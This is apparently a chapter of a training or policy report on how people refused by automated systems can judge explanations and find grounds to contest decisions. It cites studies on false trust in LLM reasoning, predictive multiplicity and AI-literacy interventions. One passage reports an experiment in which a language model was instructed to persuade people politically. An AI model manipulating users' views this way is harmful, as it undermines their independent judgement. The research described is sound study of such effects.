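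Discrimination is only one kind of error. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied wrong answers from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They gave high-school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, together with the AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. The researchers chose people who knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly too little to solve the problem. Many people who receive a technical explanation from a bank or insurer are in a similar position.

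Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers. The last column shows how well each group told right answers from wrong ones (d′), calculated here from the group averages.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
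| A summary of the AI's written reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The AI's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

The one-sided arguments made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. People who saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers. By d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, people who read the full reasoning did just as well, so the figures do not quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only arguments for and against truly improved this ability. However, people who read the full reasoning accepted more right answers and as many wrong ones as people who had no explanation. They could have caught more errors with the same sensitivity if they had been readier to doubt.

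Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone could easily produce the seven-point drop in wrong acceptances. The results are stronger evidence against relying on a persuasive explanation than for any particular remedy.

The clearest warning is that people can find an explanation helpful even when the AI's answer is wrong. Participants found the full reasoning helpful in 57% of cases, and in those cases they accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time. Only about 55% of those answers were right, as calculated here from the published rates. With one-sided arguments, participants accepted 69% of the answers whose explanation they had found helpful, and about 51% of those answers were right. Because half of all the answers were right, finding an explanation helpful was almost worthless as evidence that the answer was correct.

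*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of 205 people, likewise found that those who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones, while those who relied on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers less.

### When explanations help

Explanations can also help people. In the lending experiment, the chart helped people recognise bias when it showed gender openly. In the exam study, explanations helped when people did not already know the answer. On problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, they judged 47% of answers correctly without an explanation and between 52% and 64% with one. On problems they said they could not solve, the share rose from 47% to between 51% and 59%. On problems whose answer they already knew, they judged 80% correctly without an explanation, and no kind of explanation improved on that.

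In interviews by Binns and colleagues, explanations also helped participants by giving them something specific to object to. One complained that a lender had not considered the applicant's credit score, and another thought it had given existing debts too much weight. Both objections were possible grounds for a challenge, even though neither identified a mistake in the data.

In a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people which explanations would best show a refused applicant what they could use to contest the decision. The most popular choice gave both the weight of each factor and the changes that would have reversed the result. When asked what they would contest, 28 participants named the factors or their weights, and ten named the use of AI itself. However, participants judged only which explanations looked useful and did not have to build a challenge from them.

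Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a theoretical account of what an explanation can add. They consider a decision-maker who sees all the relevant data, X, and the model's prediction, Ŷ. The explanation, Z, is computed from those two things alone. Let R stand for the best average result that an ideal reasoner could achieve with the information in brackets. Guo and colleagues prove that

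R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, because it only rearranges information she already has. It can help real people by drawing their attention to something they would have missed, but it can also draw their attention to the wrong thing. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions people made with AI.

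Unlike the decision-maker in this proof, an affected person knows her real circumstances but has not seen the data that the organisation recorded about her, so an explanation can give her new facts. Its usefulness depends on whether it does. A lender that writes "Our records show debts of €14,000" gives her the figure it believed, which she can check against her bank statements, whereas "Your debts were too high" gives her only the lender's reasoning.

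### How far the findings apply to affected people

No study described here tested whether people could tell if a real refusal they had received was wrong. The table shows what each study asked its participants to do.

| Study | Participants' task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yurrita and colleagues | Judge a fictional person's refused loan | Perceived fairness |
| Henning and Langenbach | Judge fictional refusals by public bodies | Perceived fairness |
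| Binns and colleagues | Judge fictional decisions about other people | Perceived justice |
| *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* | Respond to algorithmic decisions, online and in a field experiment with a technology firm | Customer satisfaction and perceived fairness |
| Schmude and colleagues | Decide whether an institution should adopt a system | Self-rated understanding and confidence |
| Goyal and colleagues | Act as lenders | Recognition of bias and fairness of their own predictions |
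| Palod and colleagues | Judge an AI's exam answers | Acceptance of right and wrong answers |
| Fan and colleagues | Rate their trust in an AI's answers | Trust in right and wrong answers |

The people Schmude and colleagues interviewed came closest to being affected people. They included job-seekers and retired people, as well as employment counsellors and care workers, but nobody had refused them anything. The studies that measured errors put participants in the position of a lender or a chatbot user.

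Someone who has just lost a flat or a benefit will probably be harder to reassure than a study participant reading about a stranger's refusal. People tend to think a process is fairer when it gives them what they want, which is why Yurrita and colleagues described somebody else's refusal. The fairness experiments may therefore overstate how much a good letter reassures the person it concerns. That person's suspicion alone is not enough to judge whether the refusal is wrong, since correct refusals also disappoint people.

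She does have one advantage over most participants in the exam study. Participants judged answers well when they already knew the solution, and she often knows the facts about her own income, address, work history and health. But when the question is how a model weighs those facts, she is much more like the students who could not solve the problem.

### What to tell people about a fluent explanation

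A trainer can put the main point in a few sentences:

> A letter explaining a wrong decision can sound as reasonable as one explaining a right decision, so it's worth checking every fact about you in the letter before you decide whether you agree.

An explanation can give an applicant facts to check, but good writing alone doesn't show that the decision was right. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of refusals rest on a mistake in the applicant's record. If the organisation's software writes equally polished letters for right and wrong refusals, receiving one leaves the chance of a mistake at 10%. Now suppose the letter lists the recorded figures and half of all mistakes would show up in them. If the applicant checks the figures and finds no mismatch, the chance falls to about 5%. If she finds one, she knows the record is wrong, although the organisation might have refused her on the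 correct figures too.

Trainees can work through a letter in four steps:

1. Underline every fact about yourself, such as an income, a date or a debt, and compare it with your own documents.
2. Cross out statements of purpose and general references to rules. They may be true, but they do not show that the decision about you was right.
3. Look at the factors that counted against you, and ask whether any of them could stand in for your age, sex, race or another protected characteristic.
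4. Write down the best argument against the decision before you decide whether to accept it.

The evidence for writing out the opposing argument is thin because it rests on the small exam study, but the exercise takes only a few minutes. The other steps point people to things they can check or question, and apply whether a human or an AI wrote the letter.

Trainers should not tell people to distrust explanations in general, because that would make them more willing to object to right decisions as well as wrong ones. A clumsy explanation doesn't prove that the decision is wrong. In the exam study, about 44% of the AI's answers were right even when participants found its full reasoning unhelpful.

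Some letters will contain nothing left to check after the second step. The explanation then gives the applicant no evidence for or against the decision, so she should neither accept it nor conclude that it is wrong, but ask for the data the organisation used.

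## Checking the reasoning and finding grounds

Once a refused person has the reasons and data behind a decision, she needs to work out whether they give her grounds to challenge it. A course can teach her to ask four questions, in this order:

1. Is the data about me correct?
2. Does the decision leave out something decisive?
3. Does the conclusion follow?
4. Would an equally good model have decided otherwise?

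A person refused by an AI system can often find wrong or missing facts by checking their own documents, and one such fact may be enough to reverse the decision. Faulty reasoning is harder to spot, and finding it usually only gets the decision reconsidered. To learn what other models would have decided, the person needs the organisation's cooperation. No experiment seems to have tested this order of checks (facts, then reasoning, then other models) on people with real refusals, so the case for it rests on argument.

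Much of that argument comes from Freiesleben and colleagues. They call a refusal normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically incorrect if the bank's own policy required it to lend to her. Both standards come from the bank. Most disputes are negotiated without going to court, and a bank will find it hard to dismiss an objection that its own aims support. Three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal by these standards: incorrect data, decisive facts that the system ignored, and disagreement among equally good models.

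### Is the data about me correct?

In an invented example, a letting agency scores applicants for a flat and accepts anyone with at least 620 points:

score = 700 − 90 × (eviction on record) − 30 × (late payments) + 40 × (each full £300 of monthly income above £2,000)

One applicant earns £2,000 a month and has paid her rent late once. The agency's data supplier has also added to her file the eviction of another woman with the same name. She scores 700 − 90 − 30 = 580, and the agency refuses her.

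The agency then tells her, as a counterfactual explanation, that she would have got the flat if she had earned £300 more a month. This is true, because the extra income would have raised her score to 620. But if she acts on it, she will look for better-paid work while the eviction stays on her file and counts against her at the next agency. With a correct record, she would have scored 670 and got the flat on her present income.

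Huang and Grote (2026) describe a similar case in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. An explanation that mentioned the ratio would alert her to the error, but many other changes would also have reversed the refusal, and the bank might mention one of those instead. It is simpler for the bank to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

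A wrong entry justifies a reversal only if it changed the result. Had the applicant for the flat paid late three times, she would have scored 520 with the false eviction and 610 without it, and the agency would have refused her either way. To find out whether an error mattered, she needs what-if access, meaning the ability to have the system re-run with changed or corrected data. These are some of the results she could get:

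| Data entered | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 580 | Refused |
| Income of £2,300 | 620 | Accepted |
| No late payment | 610 | Refused |
| No eviction | 670 | Accepted |

Only the run without the eviction gives her a ground for contesting the decision, because only that run uses accurate information about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a result shows the refusal to be epistemically incorrect if the applicant can prove the corrected fact and the model decides correctly given correct data. The agency could deny the second condition only by questioning the model it uses to refuse people.

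Huang and Grote want people to choose their own what-if queries, up to a limit, because unlimited queries could let an outsider reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. They leave open whether someone should use her queries to test the most likely explanations or spread them across different kinds of data. If she has already found a false entry, she should test that first. If nothing looks wrong, spreading the queries makes more sense. Huang and Grote also recommend help from a caseworker, because people don't always know which facts about themselves matter, just as a patient with a headache may not think to mention a change in routine.

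Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation of a fully automated decision may include what-if access, but this is not settled law. An applicant can still ask the organisation to run the corrected data itself and send her both results.

Re-running a decision with changed data gives better evidence than a statement about what the result would have been, particularly if a language model made the decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports tests in which language models made predictions, such as a patient's risk of heart disease, and then had to name the smallest change in the data that would have reversed them. In most cases, the prediction stayed the same when the researchers made that change. When allowed to name a change of any size, the models usually found one that worked, but it was far larger than necessary. Newer models may do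 better. Even so, an applicant who reads that £300 more would have been enough should ask whether anyone re-ran the decision with that figure.

### Does it leave out something decisive?

A system can have correct data and still reach the wrong decision because it wasn't built to take account of a fact that matters. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. Their example is a student accused of cheating by a professor, who produces her drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. The letting agency's formula can't take account of a guarantor's promise to cover the rent, or of the fact that a payment was late because the landlord had changed banks.

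The mathematical case for considering such evidence is that a decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information will, on average, make no more mistakes with more of it than with less. An extra fact can still mislead in a single case. An organisation may also point out that applicants volunteer only the facts that favour them.

What-if access doesn't help here because the model cannot take the missing fact as an input. The applicant has to explain why the fact should change the result, and she will do this better if she knows what the organisation was trying to predict. If it was predicting the risk of unpaid rent, for example, a guarantor is much more relevant than a warm letter from a colleague.

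Organisations often leave out this information about purpose. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people need to know the aims and values behind a system as well as how it works. One of their examples is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability and help counsellors choose support for them. A jobseeker who knew this could point to a recent qualification missing from her file, or object that employability is the wrong basis for sharing out support. The second objection is about the policy, so an appeal over one rating is unlikely to settle it. Kolářová and Schmude see this as a reason to explain a system's aims, so that people can choose the right channel for their complaint.

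A pattern that a system relies on may also not apply to a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue doesn't hold for him.

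Yaojun's objection defeats the model's reason but not necessarily its conclusion. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so a reviewer might make the same prediction on different grounds. Trainees should therefore practise explaining both why the reason fails in their case and why the result should be different. This takes knowledge that many people lack. Yaojun has to know about iron, anaemia and his own illness, and Huang and Grote concede that this is a lot to ask.

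### What an odd explanation can prove

Sometimes the facts are right and complete, but the explanation makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit cases. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382, although asking for 38 more should not make anyone a safer borrower. The researchers show that this proves only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among similar cases, not necessarily in this one, so it is not enough on its own to overturn the refusal.

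An example based on one of their proofs shows why. A bank lends to people who are more than 50% likely to repay. One applicant's true likelihood is 20%, the model estimates 40%, and the bank refuses her. An almost identical applicant's true likelihood is 26%, but the model estimates 52%, and the bank accepts him. She can rightly complain that the bank treated two similar people differently. But the bank's error was accepting him, and if it corrected that error, it would refuse them both.

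They reach similar conclusions about three common kinds of explanation. Each kind can conflict with a sensible rule of thumb, and the table shows the most that such a conflict can prove.

| Explanation | What it gives the applicant | Rule of thumb it may clash with | What the clash proves at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A similar case with the opposite result | Similar people should get the same decision | A wrong decision about her or someone similar |
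| LIME | The direction in which each factor pushes the result in cases like hers, estimated by fitting a simple formula to the model's outputs | A higher income should not count against anyone | A wrong probability for her or someone similar |
| Anchors | A set of conditions under which the result almost never changes | Certain facts should be enough for acceptance | A wrong decision about her or someone similar |

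Even these modest conclusions hold only if the rule of thumb is right, and sometimes it isn't. A lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old with the same finances. Very high earnings can go with unstable self-employment, which makes a borrower riskier.

Most models make mistakes somewhere, so a clash is only weak evidence about one person. The model in the loan example was right about 68% of its test cases, while accepting everyone would have been right about 70%. An applicant who learned this would have a much better complaint, but it would be against using the model at all.

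Huang and Grote set a lower bar. They distinguish information that should start a review from information that should overturn the decision, and they count a decision as contestable once there is enough to start a review. An odd explanation can be enough. The two papers mostly address different questions, and a trainee can use both. She can mention the 38 extra as a reason to review her file, but she shouldn't present it as proof that she deserves the loan.

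### An accurate system can be wrong about most people it flags

An organisation may answer a challenge by saying that its system is about 95% accurate. In another invented example, a benefits agency checks 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 have committed fraud.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

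The system classifies 9,470 of the 10,000 people correctly (160 + 9,310), or 94.7%, but 490 of the 650 people it flags, about 75%, are honest. It catches 80% of the fraudulent claimants and wrongly flags only 5% of the honest ones, but most flags are still wrong because there are 49 times as many honest claimants as fraudulent ones. If 2,000 of the 10,000 had committed fraud, the same rates would give 1,600 correct flags and 400 wrong ones, so 80% of the flags would be right.

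The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to how likely a flagged person is to be honest, and a system that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate. It is more useful to ask the agency how many of the people it flagged turned out to be honest when investigated.

The answer can give a flagged claimant an argument based on the agency's own policy. Suppose the agency imposes a penalty only when fraud is more likely than not. If the flag is the only evidence against her, there is about a 25% chance that she committed fraud, so penalizing her would break that policy. She would still need her payslips to show that she is honest. The flag is also still a good reason for an official to check her file, because flagged claimants are about 12 times as likely as the average claimant to have committed fraud.

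Huang and Grote say that someone like Yaojun, facing a model that is 95% accurate, has to argue that he is probably among the 5% of cases it gets wrong. This can overstate what he has to prove when the predicted outcome is rare. In the fraud example, a flagged claimant has probably been flagged wrongly, even before she produces any evidence.

### Proxies and protected characteristics

Overall accuracy can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose that 1,960 of the 9,800 honest claimants live in one district and receive half of the 490 wrong flags. The system is still 94.7% accurate, but 12.5% of honest people in that district face a false accusation, compared with about 3% elsewhere.

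A claimant cannot see this pattern in her own file, but she can ask whether her postcode, which can be a proxy for race, affected the result. With what-if access, she can have the system re-run with a different postcode and everything else unchanged. If the flag disappears, her postcode made the difference. If it stays, she has not ruled out discrimination, because other data may carry the same information.

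Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside because researchers on fairness already discuss it widely, but they accept that it can be a reason to contest a decision. Huang and Grote argue that a counterfactual can be a strong ground for doing so. If a jobseeker would have got an interview had he been white and otherwise the same, he can demand a review, even if the employer's letter names a smaller change that would also have got him one. The counterfactual shows that race made a difference in his own case, which is a much stronger ground than an error somewhere among similar people.

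Contesting a decision based on a proxy requires more argument. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and sued over employers' use of personality tests to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. He needed evidence that a better test result would have got him an interview, that his illness had lowered his result, and that the illness didn't affect his work. Reports from his earlier jobs supported the last point. An applicant without such reports would have found the counterfactual about the test result much less useful.

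People also need to know which changes to test. A model might refuse a Black woman and still refuse her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Three characteristics give seven combinations of changes to check, and five give 31. An organisation that chooses which explanations to send can easily leave out the revealing one. Trainees should therefore ask for a test of the specific characteristic or proxy they suspect, and an adviser who has seen similar cases can help them choose it.

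### Would an equally good model have decided otherwise?

Model builders must make choices that have no single right answer, such as which years of past data to use. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but lead to different decisions about the same person. This is called predictive multiplicity.

Suppose that a bank trains ten equally good models and uses one of them to refuse an applicant. When the bank runs her data through all ten, seven refuse her and three approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues take the smaller of the two shares as their estimate:

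θ̂ = min(share approving, share refusing) = min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3

Under the bank's own policy, she should get either an approval or a refusal. If she should get an approval, the seven models that refuse her are wrong, and if she should get a refusal, the three that approve her are wrong. Either way, at least three of the ten models are wrong about her, so a bank that picked one of them at random would have at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong.

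This probability concerns how the bank chose its model. It does not mean that there is a 30% chance that this refusal is wrong. Among applicants with the same seven-to-three split, the estimate would be 0.3 whether all of them should be refused, making every refusal right, or all should be approved, making every refusal wrong. To work out the chance that this refusal is wrong, the applicant would need to know how often people with such a split deserve approval, which can't be learned from the ten models.

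The estimate can never exceed 0.5 either, because it is always the smaller share. So disagreement among models cannot, on its own, show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. But it does show that the result depended partly on an arbitrary choice, and that the bank needs some other reason to prefer refusing her.

The argument also depends on several conditions:

- **The data is correct.** If all ten models receive the same false eviction, all ten may refuse, and the estimate is 0. The applicant should therefore correct her record before she asks about other models.
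- **The models are equally good.** If the bank has sound reasons to think its chosen model better than the others, their disagreement counts for less.
- **The bank did not select the models to agree.** It should draw them at random from the plausible ones, without regard to her case.
- **There are enough models.** A small set tends to understate disagreement. If the full range of models were split evenly, sets of ten would give an average estimate of about 0.38 instead of 0.5, as calculated here.

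*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same measure under the name "conflict ratio" and tests how to calculate it. One experiment used artificial data in which it was known which cases were impossible to predict. Training 10,000 models on the same data missed much of the disagreement about those cases, while training just 200 models, each on a fresh random sample of the data, revealed most of it. An organisation can therefore get a useful estimate from relatively few models, but it can also get a reassuring zero by training near-copies of one model. An applicant who hears that all the other models agreed should ask how those models differed from one another.

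The experiment counted models as comparable if their accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's. A bank could fairly object that a model ten points worse is not equally good, so she should also ask how accurate the other models were.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that reporting conflict ratios would help providers comply with the AI Act, which requires information about a high-risk system's accuracy for specific persons. They also advise organisations to use the ratio to decide which cases need a human, and accept that this goes further than the Act. Since most of the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, an applicant can ask for the ratio but probably cannot insist on it.

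### How often equally good models disagree

Disagreement between models may be limited to borderline cases. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied how models predict reoffending in Catalonia, where prisons have used the risk tool RisCanvi since 2009. They built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of these people, and two randomly chosen models agreed about a given person 91% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the cut-off.

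The models could agree and still be wrong. Similar models in the study classified only about 65% of people correctly and tended to make the same mistakes, so every available model can make the same error about a person.

These results suggest that someone who can't get an organisation to run other models could instead ask an easier question, which is how far her score was from the cut-off. The closer it was, the more likely it is that another model would have decided differently. Even a wide margin doesn't exclude this, because models sometimes disagree widely about the same person.

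If an official made the final decision, a different score might not have changed it. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, randomly drawn from one of two similarly accurate models. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

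The officers read whole applications, and the university used no cut-off score, so the result may not carry over to a hurried official who approves whatever recommendation appears on the screen. The experiment also could not rule out a gain of about one percentage point, which would have raised these applicants' chances by roughly a quarter, since only about 4% of them got in. Still, an applicant whose case went to a human has to argue both that an equally good model would have scored her differently and that the official relied on the score.

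### When a language model screens applications

Employers who use language models to judge CVs face a related problem. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) found that three language models gave differing final judgements on 39% of CVs. That doesn't establish predictive multiplicity, because the three may not be equally accurate. The same score can also mean different things from different models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) asked four language models to score CVs from 0 to 100 and to say whether to shortlist the applicant. The cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across the models. One model might therefore shortlist an applicant it scores at 60, while another rejects an applicant with the same score.

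A single model can also give inconsistent results. In the same audit, all four models chose the stronger of two CVs significantly more often when it came second. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed the wording and layout of CVs but not the qualifications. Llama-3.1-8B reversed 29.6% of its choices between pairs of candidates, and Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. Both are small models from 2024, and an employer may well use a better one.

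A rejected applicant can ask the employer to run her CV again with the same facts in a different layout, or in a different position among the CVs. If the result changes, the employer can't say that her qualifications alone decided it, though the change doesn't prove that she was the best candidate. This is a better ground for contesting the decision than disagreement among several models, because it concerns the system that rejected her and the employer can check it without training a new model.

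### Who should get the benefit of the doubt

If equally good models disagree about someone, the organisation needs a rule for deciding. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They compare this to an automatic appeal, because prisoners rarely have the information to contest a score themselves. In their test, compared with using a single model, the rule reduced the share of people wrongly classed as likely reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of actual reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%.

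They defend the rule for punitive decisions, where overestimating the risk harms the person being judged. It suits fraud accusations better than flat applications, because a landlord with one flat who gives one applicant the benefit of the doubt has to turn another away. A trainee who receives evidence that an organisation's models disagree can therefore ask what rule it follows in such cases and why that rule should count against her.

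## Teaching people to doubt the right decisions

The checks described so far take time and effort. A course also has to get people to use them when they receive a refusal, and to object only when a check finds a problem. Researchers have tested several ways of making people more careful with AI: a short lesson, a warning, practice with feedback, a game in which the learner plays the AI, and a rule that people commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's.

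None of these trials used decisions about the participants themselves. Pupils solved problems with a chatbot, online workers classified pictures or discussed politics, and nobody stood to lose a flat or a benefit. The trials measure how people take advice from an AI. But a refused applicant has not asked for advice, usually dislikes the result, and often knows the facts it should be based on.

### Short lessons

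A short lesson can make people doubt the wrong things. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 final-year Estonian school students to read one of two texts. One briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, four of which were wrong.

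| Text | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% | 0.73 |
| Lesson | 48.7% | 36.8% | 0.37 |

The fall in how often students accepted wrong advice could easily be due to chance, but the rise in how often they rejected right advice was statistically significant. With only 36 students, the d′ values, calculated here from the group averages, are too imprecise to show that the lesson harmed their judgement, and they give no sign that it helped.

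Students who rejected wrong advice usually did not find the right answer either. Of the 69 times they rejected it, they chose correctly among the four options 22 times, about 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. A person contesting a refusal has an easier task when finding a single wrong fact in her record is enough.

Telling trainees to slow down may not help much. Students who spent longer on the puzzles accepted less of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice. This is only a correlation in a very small group.

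Other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023), in which people who read a five-minute text accepted wrong advice less often and rejected right advice less often. They also cite Chiang and Yin (2021), who reduced over-reliance with a short text warning people that a model does worse on unfamiliar data. That text may have worked because it told people in which cases to expect errors.

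A longer workshop changed what pupils did with their doubts. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught some classes of 13- to 15-year-olds in a French school for two hours. The pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes and discussed flawed answers. In small groups they then predicted whether a question would get a good answer, put it to a chatbot, judged the reply and improved the question.

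Two days later, these pupils and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. For each problem the researchers suggested a question to ask it, and half of the suggestions left out something the chatbot needed to know. The results cover 116 pupils:

- Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor questions, against 66.7% in the control group.
- When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9%.
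- They scored 11.4 out of 20 on the problems, against 10.3.
- Their sensitivity to poor questions (d′) was 0.53, against 0.28, a difference that chance could explain.

Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop did more to help pupils act on problems they noticed than to help them notice problems. That is still worth teaching, because someone who has been refused and has only a vague doubt can ask the organisation a question. Asking is much easier than appealing and may give them a ground for appeal. However, which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test.

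### Warnings

A warning of a few sentences can be enough to make people resist an AI that is trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss a political question with a language model instructed to change their minds, usually by arguing against their initial view. Some participants first read a warning that such models can sound confident while making mistakes, and that someone may have prompted the models to persuade or to present only one side.

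The warning cut the change in people's views by 48.1%, with a margin of error from 36.8% to 59.5%. The absolute effect was small, about two points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations had not moved people very far. Telling participants which side the model would argue had no detectable additional effect. Participants' general trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

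Orchinik and Rand didn't score the quality of the model's arguments, so the warning may have made people less persuaded by good arguments as well as bad ones. They leave this question to future work, which should look for ways to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical.

Warnings against wrong advice have worked less consistently. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. A patient was ill if, for example, dark cells outnumbered light ones. An AI gave advice on 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of cells. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI. The table shows how often they misjudged pictures with the mix that the AI got wrong.

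| Experiment | What participants received | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Notice that 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Notice that 80% of the advice is right | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No notice | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | General warning that AI can be wrong or biased | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
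| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

(The figures for experiment 2 average two versions of the task.)

In the first experiment, the only clear difference was between the students who read that 20% of the advice was wrong and those who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI phase. The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third, although the wording was the same. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected people once the AI was off, because the warned group then did about as well as people who had never seen the AI's advice. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly at that point, so the evidence is weak.

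In the last row, people who worked alone misjudged 4% of the pictures, so they could do the task. When the screen showed wrong advice, about a third of judgements were wrong, whether or not people had been warned.

### Knowing that some answers are wrong

General wariness was enough in Orchinik and Rand's persuasion experiments, because every model was trying to change the participant's mind and she already had an opinion to keep. In the Estonian puzzle experiment, four of the eight suggested answers were right. A student who had learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes still had to work out which four were wrong, and she could not learn that from the lesson.

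Suppose a course leads people to dismiss 30 of every 100 AI messages instead of 10, without helping them tell sound messages from manipulative ones. If all 100 messages are manipulative, people dismiss 20 more of them, and the course looks like a success. If 50 are manipulative and 50 are sound, they dismiss 10 more manipulative messages but also 10 more sound ones.

A little algebra shows when untargeted doubt does harm. Let e be the share of AI answers that are wrong, and q the share that a person doubts at random. If each question has only two possible answers, the share she gets right is

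(1 − e)(1 − q) + eq = (1 − e) − q(1 − 2e).

If fewer than half of an AI's answers are wrong, rejecting some at random makes a person less accurate on average. Someone who learns that 20% of the answers are wrong, and so rejects 20% of them at random, is right 68% of the time, compared with 80% if she had accepted them all. With refusals, objecting more often can still be worthwhile when errors do serious harm, as the earlier cost example showed, but it helps much more if she can tell which refusals are likely to be wrong.

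In some experiments, people's doubts are close to random. The advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected good advice. By this report's calculation, they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, a d′ of about 0.31, where 0 is chance. Explanations and more detailed advice made people follow the AI more often but didn't help them tell when it was wrong. Even with the richest version, participants responded correctly to the advice 66.9% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it.

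Knowing the error rate doesn't solve this problem. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated its error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than the estimates of the two groups who had read about it. But they followed the wrong advice more than either of those groups.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing people how unsure an AI is of its answers makes them more accurate. The study had 192 participants and eight hard medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. Some participants saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, some for each step of the reasoning and some for each word. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People who saw word-by-word scores agreed with the AI more often, and those who saw scores for each step made fewer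 outside checks, such as web searches.

A warning could help a refused person judge the decision better if it prompts her to compare the refusal letter with her own records. If the letter contains nothing she can check, the warning will probably just strengthen her existing belief, which in most cases is that the organisation should have said yes.

### Practice with feedback

Practice gives people the information that a warning leaves out, at least for the cases they practise on. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions with advice from a language model and then learned the right answers. Within a few rounds, they had adjusted their reliance on the model to match its accuracy.

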